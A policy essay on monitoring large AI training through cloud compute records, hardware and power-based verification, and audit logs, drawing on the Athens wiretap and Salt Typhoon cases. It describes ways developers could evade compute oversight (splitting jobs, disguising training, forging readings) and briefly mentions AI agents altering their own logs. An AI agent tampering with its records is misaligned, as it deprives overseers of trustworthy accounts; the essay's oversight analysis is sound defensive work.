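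Foreign customers may see this differently. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico report reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes other governments' growing unease about the US government's apparent control over American models. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had reportedly asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology. A law with that name would make the diplomats' job harder. But its written conditions and right of appeal might reassure a foreign hospital or bank more than another sudden export order would.

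## The case for narrow records: report how much computing is used, not what is said

A government could track the largest AI projects without reading anyone's prompts. Cloud companies already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and a law could require them to keep those records and report the heaviest users. Heim and colleagues proposed a similar scheme in 2024. In *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) argues that the US Constitution probably allows the government to demand routine figures on computing use. Lu expects serious legal challenges if the government forces a provider to open encrypted data or judge what a customer's model can do.

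The position resembles the distinction in American wiretap law between the numbers a suspect dials and the words on the call.

### Four jobs for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues want compute providers to act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and, in some cases, enforcers. A securer guards the buildings, machines and networks that hold its customers' models and data. Heim and colleagues judge that current precautions, if customers also do their part, would stop most opportunistic attackers but not a well-resourced state.

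A record keeper stores each large customer's identity and computing use. In many cases it would keep this information to itself until the authorities requested it under an existing legal power. A verifier checks whether the customer's description of its work matches what the machines are doing. An enforcer can slow a job, hold it until the customer shows a required approval, or cut the customer off.

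Heim and colleagues recommend keeping verification separate from enforcement. A provider that finds a discrepancy might just refer the case to a regulator. A decision to cut someone off might rest on police evidence that the provider never saw.

The scheme would cover only customers who use enough computing to train or run the most advanced models. It would include American customers, whom the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud companies left out. It is weakest when a developer owns its data centres, because the company would then be keeping records on itself. For these cases the paper suggests whistleblower schemes or direct inspections.

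### What billing and usage data show

The available data differ in how much they show and how easily a customer can falsify them.

| Data | What it can show | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Who is renting | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes | Hardly at all |
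| Power use, traffic between machines | Training or inference, and how much computing | Yes | Partly, usually at a cost in efficiency |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, in more detail | Some providers do | Partly, usually at a cost in efficiency |
| Code and training data | What the model is learning | Not normally | Not applicable |

A customer who orders tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them is probably planning to train a large model. Heim and colleagues expect large-scale training, once it starts, to keep the chips steadily busy and to produce regular patterns of traffic between machines, with little traffic to the internet.

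They suggest that the provider first ask the customer what the job is, then compare the answer with these readings and follow up on unclear cases. In earlier research, software could tell apart AI jobs that used ten different model designs with about 95% accuracy. But the researchers had run most of those jobs themselves, and real customers' work varies more. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could send an innocent customer's name to a regulator.

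### From a rental bill to an estimate

The basic calculation multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of that speed actually used × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in a number format common in AI training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they average 40% of full speed:

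10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

If all of this went into training one general-purpose model, the total would just pass the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a model above that threshold poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the model's developer.

The bill shows the number of chips and the hours, but the assumption that the chips ran at 40% of full speed may be wrong. At 30%, the same bill implies about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A provider can narrow the range with measurements from the chips, their memory or their power supply. Without those, it can still calculate an upper limit of about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the most the chips could have performed at full speed.

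Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate of computing, because a customer might train a model for a few days with one provider and then continue with another. Neither provider would record a large total, but both would record a large number of chips in use at once.

### What the number leaves out

The estimate covers everything the customer did in those 30 days. The customer may have trained one large model or ten smaller ones, or spent the month running a finished model for the public. Power and traffic readings can help distinguish these cases.

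Records of computing use can't show what a model is for. A chatbot and a model that designs proteins could use the same amount of computing, and so could a careful developer and a reckless one. Lu adds that the total would not reveal some threats, such as a small malicious change slipped into an otherwise ordinary model.

Heim and colleagues defend the measure as a first filter. They expect new capabilities and their risks to appear first in models that take a lot of computing to train, so a high total helps a regulator decide which developers to question.

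A regulator who wants more than a filter may ask the provider what the model can do. The 2024 cloud proposal moved in this direction, because its training reports depended on whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Lu's main legal objections begin when a regulator asks about a model's capabilities.

### Where the US Constitution might set limits

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable government searches, but it generally doesn't protect information that people voluntarily give to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied it to the numbers a telephone customer dialled, which the phone company recorded for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat chip rentals, hours of use and payment details the same way.

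Encrypted prompts and training data are different because the customer has taken deliberate steps to keep others out. Lu also relies on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court protected location records held by phone companies because the records were very revealing and people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. Lu argues that similar reasoning should protect encrypted data in the cloud, though no court had settled the question when the article appeared.

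The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Courts are more lenient about required commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. A report that a customer used 10,000 chips for 30 days would probably qualify, but a report that the customer's model could help a hacker might not. The provider would have to decide which activities count as malicious and guess at abilities it can't test.

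Lu's predictions depend on what a law demands:

| Demand on the provider | Fourth Amendment | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Report chips, hours and payment details | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Judge whether a model is dangerous | Depends on what the provider must inspect | Courts may apply a stricter test |
| Inspect encrypted data | Probably a search | May be too burdensome |
| Write a tool to decrypt customers' data | A search if someone uses it on protected data | Probably compelled speech |

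In the last case, the government would have to show that the requirement was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks that a tool for opening every customer's data would fail this test, because only a small fraction of the data could concern a dangerous model.

#### Where the courts disagree

Much of the relevant case law concerns companies that scan their customers' files for images of child sexual abuse. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons, but it does apply if the company is acting for the government. Appeals courts use different tests to decide whether a company is doing so. Several have accepted that companies scan for business reasons, even though the law requires them to report what they find. A cloud company that began inspecting training data only because a new law ordered it to would have difficulty arguing that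 it had business reasons.

Federal appeals courts also disagree about automatic alerts. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have held that investigators went beyond a company's own search when they opened material that software had flagged but no employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have ruled the other way. The disagreement could matter a great deal for AI because software would probably do most of the monitoring.

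Some courts have ruled that customers agree to searches when they accept a provider's terms of service. In *United States v. Warshak*, however, the Sixth Circuit held that e-mail users kept their right to privacy even though their provider had reserved a right to access their accounts.

Lu's argument about decryption tools is the weakest. Lu treats computer code as speech and cites *Bernstein*, a Ninth Circuit encryption ruling that the court later withdrew. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that *Bernstein* doesn't bind other courts and concerned software used in academic research. They consider the First Amendment status of software unsettled. Many courts protect code that expresses ideas but not code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool that only a company's engineers ever see looks more like the second kind. Lu replies that encryption also expresses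 a provider's public commitment to privacy. Apple made a compelled-speech argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved the issue.

Lu also wrote before the Supreme Court ruled on location records in *Chatrie*. That ruling might reopen the question of how much metadata the third-party doctrine leaves unprotected.

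If Lu is right about routine records, the Constitution would let the government collect them but would do little to restrict how it used them. Congress would have to set those limits, for example by specifying how long agencies may keep the records and which other agencies may see them.

### When the provider can't look inside

Confidential computing puts a technical limit on what a provider can report. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer versions of it and also let customers encrypt stored data. In Amazon's version, as Lu describes it, maintenance staff can use only a restricted set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

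A provider that offers this protection would still know how many chips the customer rented and for how long, so it could comply with a law that required it to report only those totals. A law that required it to inspect training data would force it to weaken the protection or withdraw the service.

A customer might also use this hardware to prove facts about a job. The chip runs the job in a sealed area and issues a signed statement about it, for instance that a particular safety test produced a certain score. A regulator could check the signature without seeing the model or its data. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

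### Objections to relying on totals

#### Metadata can give away content

Even a monthly total might reveal to a competitor that a developer has started training a major new model. Finer measurements are more sensitive, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some readings from individual machines could expose details of a customer's data.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites researchers who recovered a model's design and trained parameters from physical signals the hardware gives off. It also cites others who reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a model processed it.

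A law that just allowed providers to collect "metadata" would therefore be too vague. It would need to specify which measurements they may take and how often. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that a regulator could manage with less detail than the equipment can supply. They took 10 million readings a second from a chip's power cables, but their software worked almost as well with only one reading in 256.

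#### Thresholds age

As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same level of ability. If a new method needed a tenth as much computing, the customer in the worked example could get the same result with 1,000 chips in 30 days, using about 10²⁴ operations. That is far below the EU's threshold.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this progress also makes it harder to exempt small data centres from inspection. Heim and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds constantly and adding other signs of risk, such as training on biological sequence data. A regulator can revise a threshold fairly easily, but the other signs are harder to use because a provider can't normally see what data a customer is training on.

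#### Customers can divide the work

Banks have to watch for customers who split a large payment into several smaller ones to avoid a report. An AI developer could similarly split a computing job between providers. If the customer in the example rented 5,000 chips from each of two providers, each provider would calculate a total of about 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

Heim and colleagues answer that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were set just above what the current generation uses, a developer would have to split the next model's computing among more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few companies can supply computing on that scale. This answer works well for the very largest models, but not for a model that needs only twice the threshold.

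Providers could compare records to find jobs split across several providers, but this would mean sharing commercially sensitive information with competitors, possibly in breach of antitrust law. They would also need to recognise when different accounts belong to the same customer, which shell companies and forged documents can make difficult.

### Checking the work without reading it

A developer that owns its chips could simply report a false total. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how even rival governments might check such reports while keeping models and data confidential. They identified six approaches:

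- security features built into AI chips
- devices that tap the connections between chips
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with relatively little preparation, though their effectiveness is uncertain. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers could probably evade the three technical approaches until research advances substantially. They also warned that verification could concentrate power. If a device can both monitor and restrict a chip, they suggested requiring several parties to approve any restriction, which would serve as an activation control.

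Of the technical approaches researchers tested in 2026, the one with the least overhead uses readings that Nvidia's chips already produce. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy without examining code or data, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs.

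The software also misclassified about 3% of other jobs as training. At that rate, checking 10,000 such jobs would produce about 300 false alarms, so a provider would need a second check before reporting anyone.

These readings pass through software, so their reliability depends partly on who runs the hardware. A cloud company controls the underlying system and can stop a customer from altering the figures, but a developer with its own data centre could forge them unless the chips were protected against tampering.

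An outside sensor avoids this problem, though somebody has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. It let them tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for AI models new to their software.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor to check whether a chip was doing only what its operator had declared. Kimpson recorded the electrical current during permitted work, then looked for anything that didn't match. In one day's recordings, the system detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

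The test used one chip and a small model, and Kimpson did not try the detector against an operator who adapted to it. The detector also depended on a trustworthy reference recording. If an operator corrupted that recording, the detector could miss hidden training without raising an alarm.

A meter on a whole building would be less intrusive than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for power use rising and falling about once a second, as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It still detected at least 87% of runs over a full day when they used the most effective disguise tested. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to get the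 same result. However, all the power data was simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the detector.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose checking the data that enters and leaves a data centre. For each piece of traffic, a device on the network would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The auditor would receive only the hashes, and could later choose some at random and have the operator send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the auditor. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

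Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The design protects customers' text from the auditor, but the operator would have to store that text for as long as the agreement required. For a public AI service, the stored text would be customers' prompts and the model's answers, which a thief could still steal or a court could still order the operator to hand over.

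## Can the record of each use be trusted? The Athens wiretaps of 2004 and 2005

From August 2004 to March 2005, intruders used a wiretap function inside Vodafone Greece's network to tap the phones of the prime minister and about 100 other people. Vodafone Greece, then the country's largest mobile phone company, had no record that anyone had switched the function on, even though audit logs are meant to reveal such misuse.

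Much of what is publicly known about the case comes from Prevelakis and Spinellis, who read hundreds of pages of testimony given to a Greek parliamentary committee. They explain well how the system failed, and acknowledge that they are uncertain who was responsible.

### A tapping function without its request list

In Ericsson's wiretap system, a component in the switch runs the taps, and separate management software records the requests for them. An auditor checks the system by comparing the running taps with the recorded requests. Vodafone had not bought the management software, which was optional. In early 2003, its technicians upgraded its switches to a new release that included the tapping component. The switches could then tap calls without the software that would normally record each request.

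Greek law had not required the wiretap function. According to The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), Greece did not yet have laws permitting such taps, and the decree setting out the procedure for them took effect only on 10 March 2005. The function came with standard equipment, so the case is evidence about the risks of a built-in capability, whether or not a law requires it.

The two companies disagreed about whether Vodafone knew what it had received. Schneier's *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* quotes a 2006 *Wall Street Journal* article in which Vodafone said that Ericsson had never told Vodafone's top managers in Greece about the feature. Ericsson's head in Greece replied that the company had explained it through its sales staff and manuals. Ericsson's side is supported by a letter it sent with the upgrade, which mentioned the component. But a letter about a software release may never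 reach the managers who decide whether to spend millions of dollars on the full product.

The intruders installed their own software on three switches in the days before the Athens Olympics opened, and on a fourth that October. The software started taps without the usual request. When a target made or received a call, the switch sent a copy to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones, which investigators called "shadow phones". Nobody has found any recordings, so the number of calls the intruders heard is unknown.

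The targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* reports a total of 106 targeted Vodafone users.

### Three authorised targets and four taps

Suppose that courts have authorised taps on three people, A, B and C, and that an intruder has added D. The auditor subtracts the requested taps from the active ones:

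{A, B, C, D} − {A, B, C} = {D}

The auditor can find D without knowing who the intruder is or how they got in, but needs two complete and accurate lists.

| Situation | Requested taps | Active taps shown to the auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists are accurate | A, B, C | A, B, C, D | D has no matching request |
| The request list is missing | None | A, B, C, D | The auditor can't tell which tap is unauthorised |
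| A compromised switch supplies the active list | A, B, C | A, B, C | The lists match and D stays hidden |
| An insider enters a false request for D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | The lists match and D looks authorised |

Vodafone had no request list, and the intruders had also kept their taps off the switch's official list. The missing request list may have mattered less than it seems, because Vodafone had never activated the wiretap system for lawful use. The correct number of active taps was zero, so an auditor who saw even one would have known that something was wrong.

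The Register's *Greek mobile wiretap scandal unpicked* suggests that the optional management software might have served as an auditing tool. Vodafone Greece's chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, told investigators that the intruders' software worked "independently of whether the lawful interception system was activated". Koronias had an obvious interest in saying that software his company hadn't bought would not have helped, but the technical evidence supports him. The management software could have listed the requests, but an auditor would also have needed a truthful list of active taps, and the switch was not providing one.

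### Discovery through undelivered text messages

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally interfered with the forwarding of text messages. The undelivered messages triggered an automatic failure report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the cause.

The switch regularly copied its programs and data to help with repairs, and Ericsson's engineers examined these copies. They found in the copies the phone numbers the intruders were monitoring, and then found the unauthorised software itself. Older copies helped them work out when the taps had been running and who had called whom.

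The companies had therefore held evidence of the taps for months before anyone looked for it. The engineers could study the copies away from the live switch, with tools that the intruders didn't control. But the copies came from a compromised machine, and different intruders might have been able to alter them. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest preventing this with a separate monitoring computer that runs its own software.

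They also suggest checking records unrelated to wiretapping. Every tapped call triggered another call to a shadow phone, so a statistical analysis of the call logs might have shown that a few prepaid phones kept receiving calls at the same moments as government ministers. Phone companies already analysed such data to study customer trends, but they gave the job to marketing staff rather than security staff.

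### How Vodafone lost the evidence

Ericsson told Vodafone about the unauthorised software on 4 March. Vodafone's technicians isolated it on 7 March, and Koronias ordered its removal the next day, before the police could investigate. Koronias said he did this to protect customers' privacy. The head of Greece's intelligence service told the parliamentary committee that the shutdown had destroyed a lead that might have identified the culprits. The police might have located the shadow phones while they were still on.

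Prevelakis and Spinellis think the shutdown almost certainly alerted the intruders. But the timeline published with their article indicates that the shadow phones made no calls after 4 March, so the intruders may have learned of the discovery earlier.

Vodafone also lost three sets of records that might have helped to identify them:

| Record | What it might have shown | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
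| The switches' transaction logs | When someone installed the software | Vodafone kept entries for only five days, because billing data needed the storage space |
| Access logs on two of the three servers used to reach the switch controls | Who had logged in | An upgrade in July 2005 erased them, and Vodafone had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy |
| Visitor books at one site | Who had entered around the time of the January update | Vodafone destroyed them when a six-month retention period ended |

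The access logs and visitor books disappeared during the investigation. The EU AI Act also sets six months as the minimum retention period for the logs of high-risk systems. A longer period would have helped, but Vodafone mainly needed to suspend routine deletion as soon as it learned of the intrusion. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require this, because its duty to preserve data begins only after a shutdown order.

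Surviving visitor records from Intracom, a Greek company that wrote much of Ericsson's switch software, partly made up for the missing visitor books. The Vodafone site was on Intracom's campus, and visitors had to pass through Intracom's gates. But the records could not show whether Intracom's own employees had entered the site, and some people suspected those employees because they had the necessary skills.

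In December 2006 the Greek communications privacy authority, ADAE, fined Vodafone €76 million. The Independent reports that ADAE found the company had failed to protect its network adequately. According to the digital-rights network EDRi, ADAE also blamed Vodafone for obstructing its investigation and not reporting the software. Vodafone called the decision groundless and said it would challenge it in court.

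Prevelakis and Spinellis warn that punishing companies after an intrusion encourages them to hide the next one. This is a reasonable concern about fines for being broken into, but a weaker objection to fines for failing to report a break-in, since a company could avoid those by reporting it.

### What investigators and courts established

Investigators established how the taps worked and which phones received the calls. They have not settled who ran the operation.

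ADAE said in its 2006 report that the participation of Vodafone insiders was "absolutely necessary" in some phases, according to the Greek-Australian newspaper Neos Kosmos. A year later, Prevelakis and Spinellis thought an insider would have made the early stages much easier, but they found no conclusive evidence of one and considered a remote intrusion possible.

In February 2015 a Greek investigator issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy employee on spying charges. Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015) says the investigator had concluded that this person bought four phones in June 2004, three of which became shadow phones. The Intercept reports that someone moved a SIM card from one of the four phones to a phone registered to the embassy. In October 2016 a prosecutor proposed putting the former employee on trial, according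 to Statewatch's news item *GREECE*. Neither the warrant nor the proposed indictment shows that the person was guilty.

The Intercept reports that the Greek government secretly let the US National Security Agency (NSA) use the wiretap function to protect the Olympics, and that the agency kept using it afterwards without permission. Leaked NSA documents describe hacking operations against Greek telephone companies before the Games, but the account of a secret agreement depends on unnamed sources, and no court has confirmed it. The NSA and the CIA declined to comment.

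The death of Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's network planning manager, added to the speculation. He died on 9 March 2005, the day after Koronias ordered the software's removal, and the authorities treated his death as suicide. In *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had not investigated the death effectively. The court attributed the wiretaps to "persons unknown" and noted that nobody had established that Tsalikidis was involved.

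A Greek prosecutor then filed murder charges against unknown perpetrators. The charges opened a new inquiry and were not a court's finding, so the headlines *Greek phone executive's death in wiretap case ruled murder* (iNFOnews) and *Tsalikidis’ doubtful suicide has been deemed a murder* (The Press Project) overstate them. iNFOnews also reported that investigations had still not named anyone responsible for the wiretaps.

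### When the insider handles the requests

The Athens intruders made no wiretap request. An employee who handles requests could make a false one, and a scandal at Telecom Italia shows why that possibility matters.

In 2006 Italian investigators uncovered what they believed was an illegal surveillance operation going back to 1996. They suspected the phone company's former head of security of working with a senior military intelligence official and a private detective. All wiretap requests from magistrates had passed through the head of security. Estimates of the number of people tapped range from more than 5,000 to the 6,000 given in *Keys Under Doormats*.

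If someone in that position enters a false request for D, the company's request list will match its active taps. The auditor then needs a list from outside the company, such as the court's list of warrants. The court has authorised only A, B and C, so the auditor would find no warrant for D.

American carriers must record who presented the authorisation for each wiretap and who signed it, so an auditor can ask the signer whether the signature is genuine. Doing this for every tap would let one more person see the list of targets, which the separation of interception functions is partly meant to prevent. The auditor could reduce this exposure by comparing warrant numbers first and looking up names only when a number doesn't match.

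### Who keeps the record at an AI company?

Suppose police obtain a court order for the conversations of the tenant who asked an AI model to write to a landlord. An employee of the model's developer opens the stored text, and the storage system adds an entry to its audit log. If the same administrators control both the conversations and the log, an administrator, or an intruder who took over an administrator's account, could read another customer's conversations and delete the entry recording that access.

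The developer could follow Prevelakis and Spinellis's advice by immediately sending a copy of each entry to a separate computer. Different people would run that computer, and the storage system's administrators could not change or delete the copies. A compromised system might never send an entry, so the developer would also need evidence from another source, such as a measurement of how much data left the storage system.

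Each kind of oversight hook would need its own record and its own outside check:

| Use of the hook | What the audit log should record | A check from outside the system |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stored conversations | Who opened which conversations, and under which order | The court's list of orders |
| Watching for certain requests | Each change to what the system looks for and who receives alerts | A copy of the approved settings, held by another team |
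| Reporting a customer's computing use | What the company disclosed, and to which agency | The agency's own list of its requests |
| Suspending an account or stopping a model | Who gave the command, and on what authority | Customers' reports and an outside test of the service |

Secret reading is the hardest of these to detect, because the customer sees no change in the conversation. A shutdown is much easier to notice, though customers may not know who ordered it. The suspension of a single account falls between the two, since the company might attribute it to an ordinary breach of its terms.

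An AI agent may also be able to change its own records, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. A developer should therefore collect an agent's logs through a system that the agent can't alter, just as a phone company shouldn't rely only on a compromised switch's own record of its taps.

If another department keeps the separate copy, consulting it is cheap and quick, but senior managers could put pressure on both departments. An outside auditor is more independent, but becomes one more organisation that may learn whom the police are investigating. A regulator could use the copy to check the company's conduct, but would be less able to check its own use of the hook impartially.

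How often the check happens also matters. The Athens taps ran for nearly seven months. A reliable weekly comparison would have found a tap within about seven days, while an annual audit might have found it only after the intruders had left.

Vodafone's upgrade also suggests that a supplier should tell the customer's security staff about any access function in its product, even one that is switched off, and that nobody should be able to activate the function before its audit log works. These rules wouldn't stop intruders who could rewrite the software, but they would prevent a company from leaving out the log to save money.

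### Who is allowed to look?

Regulators can inspect interception systems instead of waiting for someone to report a failure. In October 2024 the Dutch telecoms inspectorate fined Vodafone €2.25 million because the security of its wiretapping system fell short of legal requirements in several areas (NL Times, *Dutch regulator fines Vodafone €2.25 mil. for poor security in wiretapped conversations*, 2024).

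Records that a government agency keeps about its own surveillance can be harder to obtain. A 2021 Greek law barred ADAE, in certain cases, from telling people that the state had watched them. Nikos Androulakis, a Greek politician, asked the authority for his file in 2022, and it refused because of that law. In 2024 Greece's highest administrative court found the blanket ban an "excessive restriction" on privacy, as Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Deems Surveillance Powers Unconstitutional* (2024) reports. The ruling did not cover a December 2022 law that is less strict but still limits the authority's powers.

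In March 2026, the same court ordered the national intelligence service to give the court its surveillance file on Thanasis Koukakis, an investigative journalist whose phone the state had tapped. To Vima's *Greece’s Top Court Orders Intelligence Agency to Open Spy Files* reports that Koukakis went to court after asking for information about the surveillance. A law on access to AI conversations would need to settle in advance whether a court or an independent authority could see the log without the agency's consent, and when the customer would be told.

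## Do mandated access points attract attackers? The Salt Typhoon intrusions

In the autumn of 2024, news reports revealed that hackers backed by the Chinese government had broken into several of the largest American phone and internet companies. The intruders took customers' call records and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. Microsoft and the American government call the group Salt Typhoon.

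Judging by the public record, the Salt Typhoon intruders probably entered through ordinary security flaws and found information about surveillance, among other things, once inside. This does not prove, as critics of CALEA say it does, that a wiretap capability built for the police will let spies in.

### What the intruders took

The FBI and CISA published their main finding on 13 November 2024. They said the intruders had broken into the networks of multiple telecommunications companies and had:

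- stolen customers' call records
- gained access to the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics
- copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders

The last item could mean the names of people under surveillance, the data that carriers had collected on them, or both. The agencies did not say that the Salt Typhoon intruders had started taps of their own, as the Athens intruders had.

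The first reports named AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, but the known scale has since grown. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) puts the count at nine or more major American providers by November 2026. *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (SC Media, 2026) reports hundreds of companies, including Viasat, Charter and Windstream. The lower figure probably counts only large American communications companies.

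In August 2025, security agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, 2025). They had found related activity in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and elsewhere since at least 2021. The hackers had also entered government, transport, hotel and military networks. Combined with phone data, hotel and transport data could help Chinese intelligence track a person's movements as well as their calls. The agencies linked the activity to three Chinese companies that supply China's military and intelligence services.

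T-Mobile largely escaped the Salt Typhoon intrusions. Its security staff spent months in 2024 looking for suspicious activity, then traced the intruders to a compromised system in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington. The company's cybersecurity chief and three colleagues cut the system's cable. T-Mobile has the same duties under CALEA as AT&T and Verizon, so its escape suggests that a carrier's own vigilance makes a large difference, however much risk the mandate adds.

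Waiting before that cut, as T-Mobile did, also matches official advice. NSA (2025) recommended that companies learn the full extent of an intruder's access before taking any visible action, because an intruder who notices a partial clean-up may keep another way in. In Athens, investigators had lost a lead because Vodafone acted too quickly.

### Through the wiretap system, or into it?

EPIC has made the strongest claim about the mandate, writing in March 2025 that the hack succeeded "by exploiting a system telcos were required to create" under CALEA. Schneier wrote more cautiously in October 2024 that the hackers "might have accessed" the wiretap systems. He also guessed from the early reporting that they had attacked an intermediary between the government and the carriers.

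Official accounts suggest that the hackers got in through the carriers' own equipment. In the 2025 advisory, government agencies reported that the hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that they had not seen the hackers use any previously unknown flaw. CISA (2025) reported that the hackers exploited large routers, the machines that direct traffic across a carrier's network, and often altered them to avoid detection. Many of these routers are hard to monitor.

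There are at least three possible accounts of what happened, and they have different implications for mandates:

| Account | What it would show about mandates | Support in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| The hackers entered the carrier through its wiretap system | The mandate opened a way in that the carrier would otherwise not have had | EPIC asserts it; the official statements do not |
| They entered through ordinary flaws, then reached the wiretap system | The mandate increased what an intruder could take or do once inside | Official findings on routers, combined with press reports about wiretap systems |
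| They entered through ordinary flaws and copied surveillance records kept elsewhere | Any carrier that answers court orders runs this risk, with or without a mandate | Fits the FBI and CISA statement, which names no system |

The best-supported explanation is that the hackers got in through ordinary flaws, but the evidence has gaps. The advisory covers a group of hackers that only partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon, and the agencies describe how that group first got in as "a critical information gap". The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (January 2025) noted that the government had not disclosed the hackers' methods or which systems they targeted.

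The other two accounts are harder to choose between. Nextgov/FCW's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the hackers had possibly been inside wiretap systems for months. The outlet's April 2026 article, *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*, is more definite. It says investigators concluded in 2024 that the hackers had breached systems that handle wiretap requests, and adds that this let them target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then campaigning for the White House.

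If that is right, the wiretap system let the hackers intercept communications as well as read court-order information. But the FBI and CISA reported the access to private communications and the access to court-order information as separate findings, and did not say that one led to the other. A hacker who controls a carrier's main routers may be able to copy unencrypted calls and texts without using the wiretap system.

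#### What would have happened without CALEA?

Even if Congress had never passed the Act, carriers would have kept call records, because they need them for billing. They would also have known the names of some people under surveillance, since federal law already required them to help with wiretaps before 1994. A spy would therefore still have had good reasons to break into AT&T.

CALEA gave carriers a standing ability to isolate any customer's communications and deliver them elsewhere. It probably also made information about wiretap targets better organised, and so easier to find and copy. The intrusions are therefore reasonable evidence that a mandate can make a break-in more damaging, but weak evidence that it makes one more likely, because there is no comparable group of large American carriers without the capability.

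Experts drew different lessons within the first week. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued that hostile states "systematically target and successfully exploit" wiretap systems. John Ackerly, a technology policy official under President George W. Bush, wanted to keep the access but set much clearer security standards for it. Green's conclusion follows most easily if the hackers came in through the wiretap system, while Ackerly's makes more sense if they came in through neglected routers. Better standards for the wiretap equipment alone would not have fixed the routers, however.

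End-to-end encryption protects the content of messages under all three accounts, though it doesn't hide who contacted whom. According to EPIC, the FBI recommended that Americans use end-to-end encrypted messages instead of ordinary texts. The advice is awkward for the bureau, which had spent decades asking for access to encrypted messages.

### An early warning, and the Chinese carriers

In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA warned that American phone networks had "major structural vulnerabilities". CISA withheld it from the public for four years, despite pressure from Congress to release it. It became available on 19 November 2026, after EPIC sued.

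One weakness it identified was SS7, a set of rules that phone networks use to exchange information about calls. Two former officials told Gallagher that the Salt Typhoon hackers did not get into American networks through SS7, though one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, argued that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the intrusions. A law that fixed only SS7 apparently would not have kept the hackers out, though standards broad enough to cover routers might have helped.

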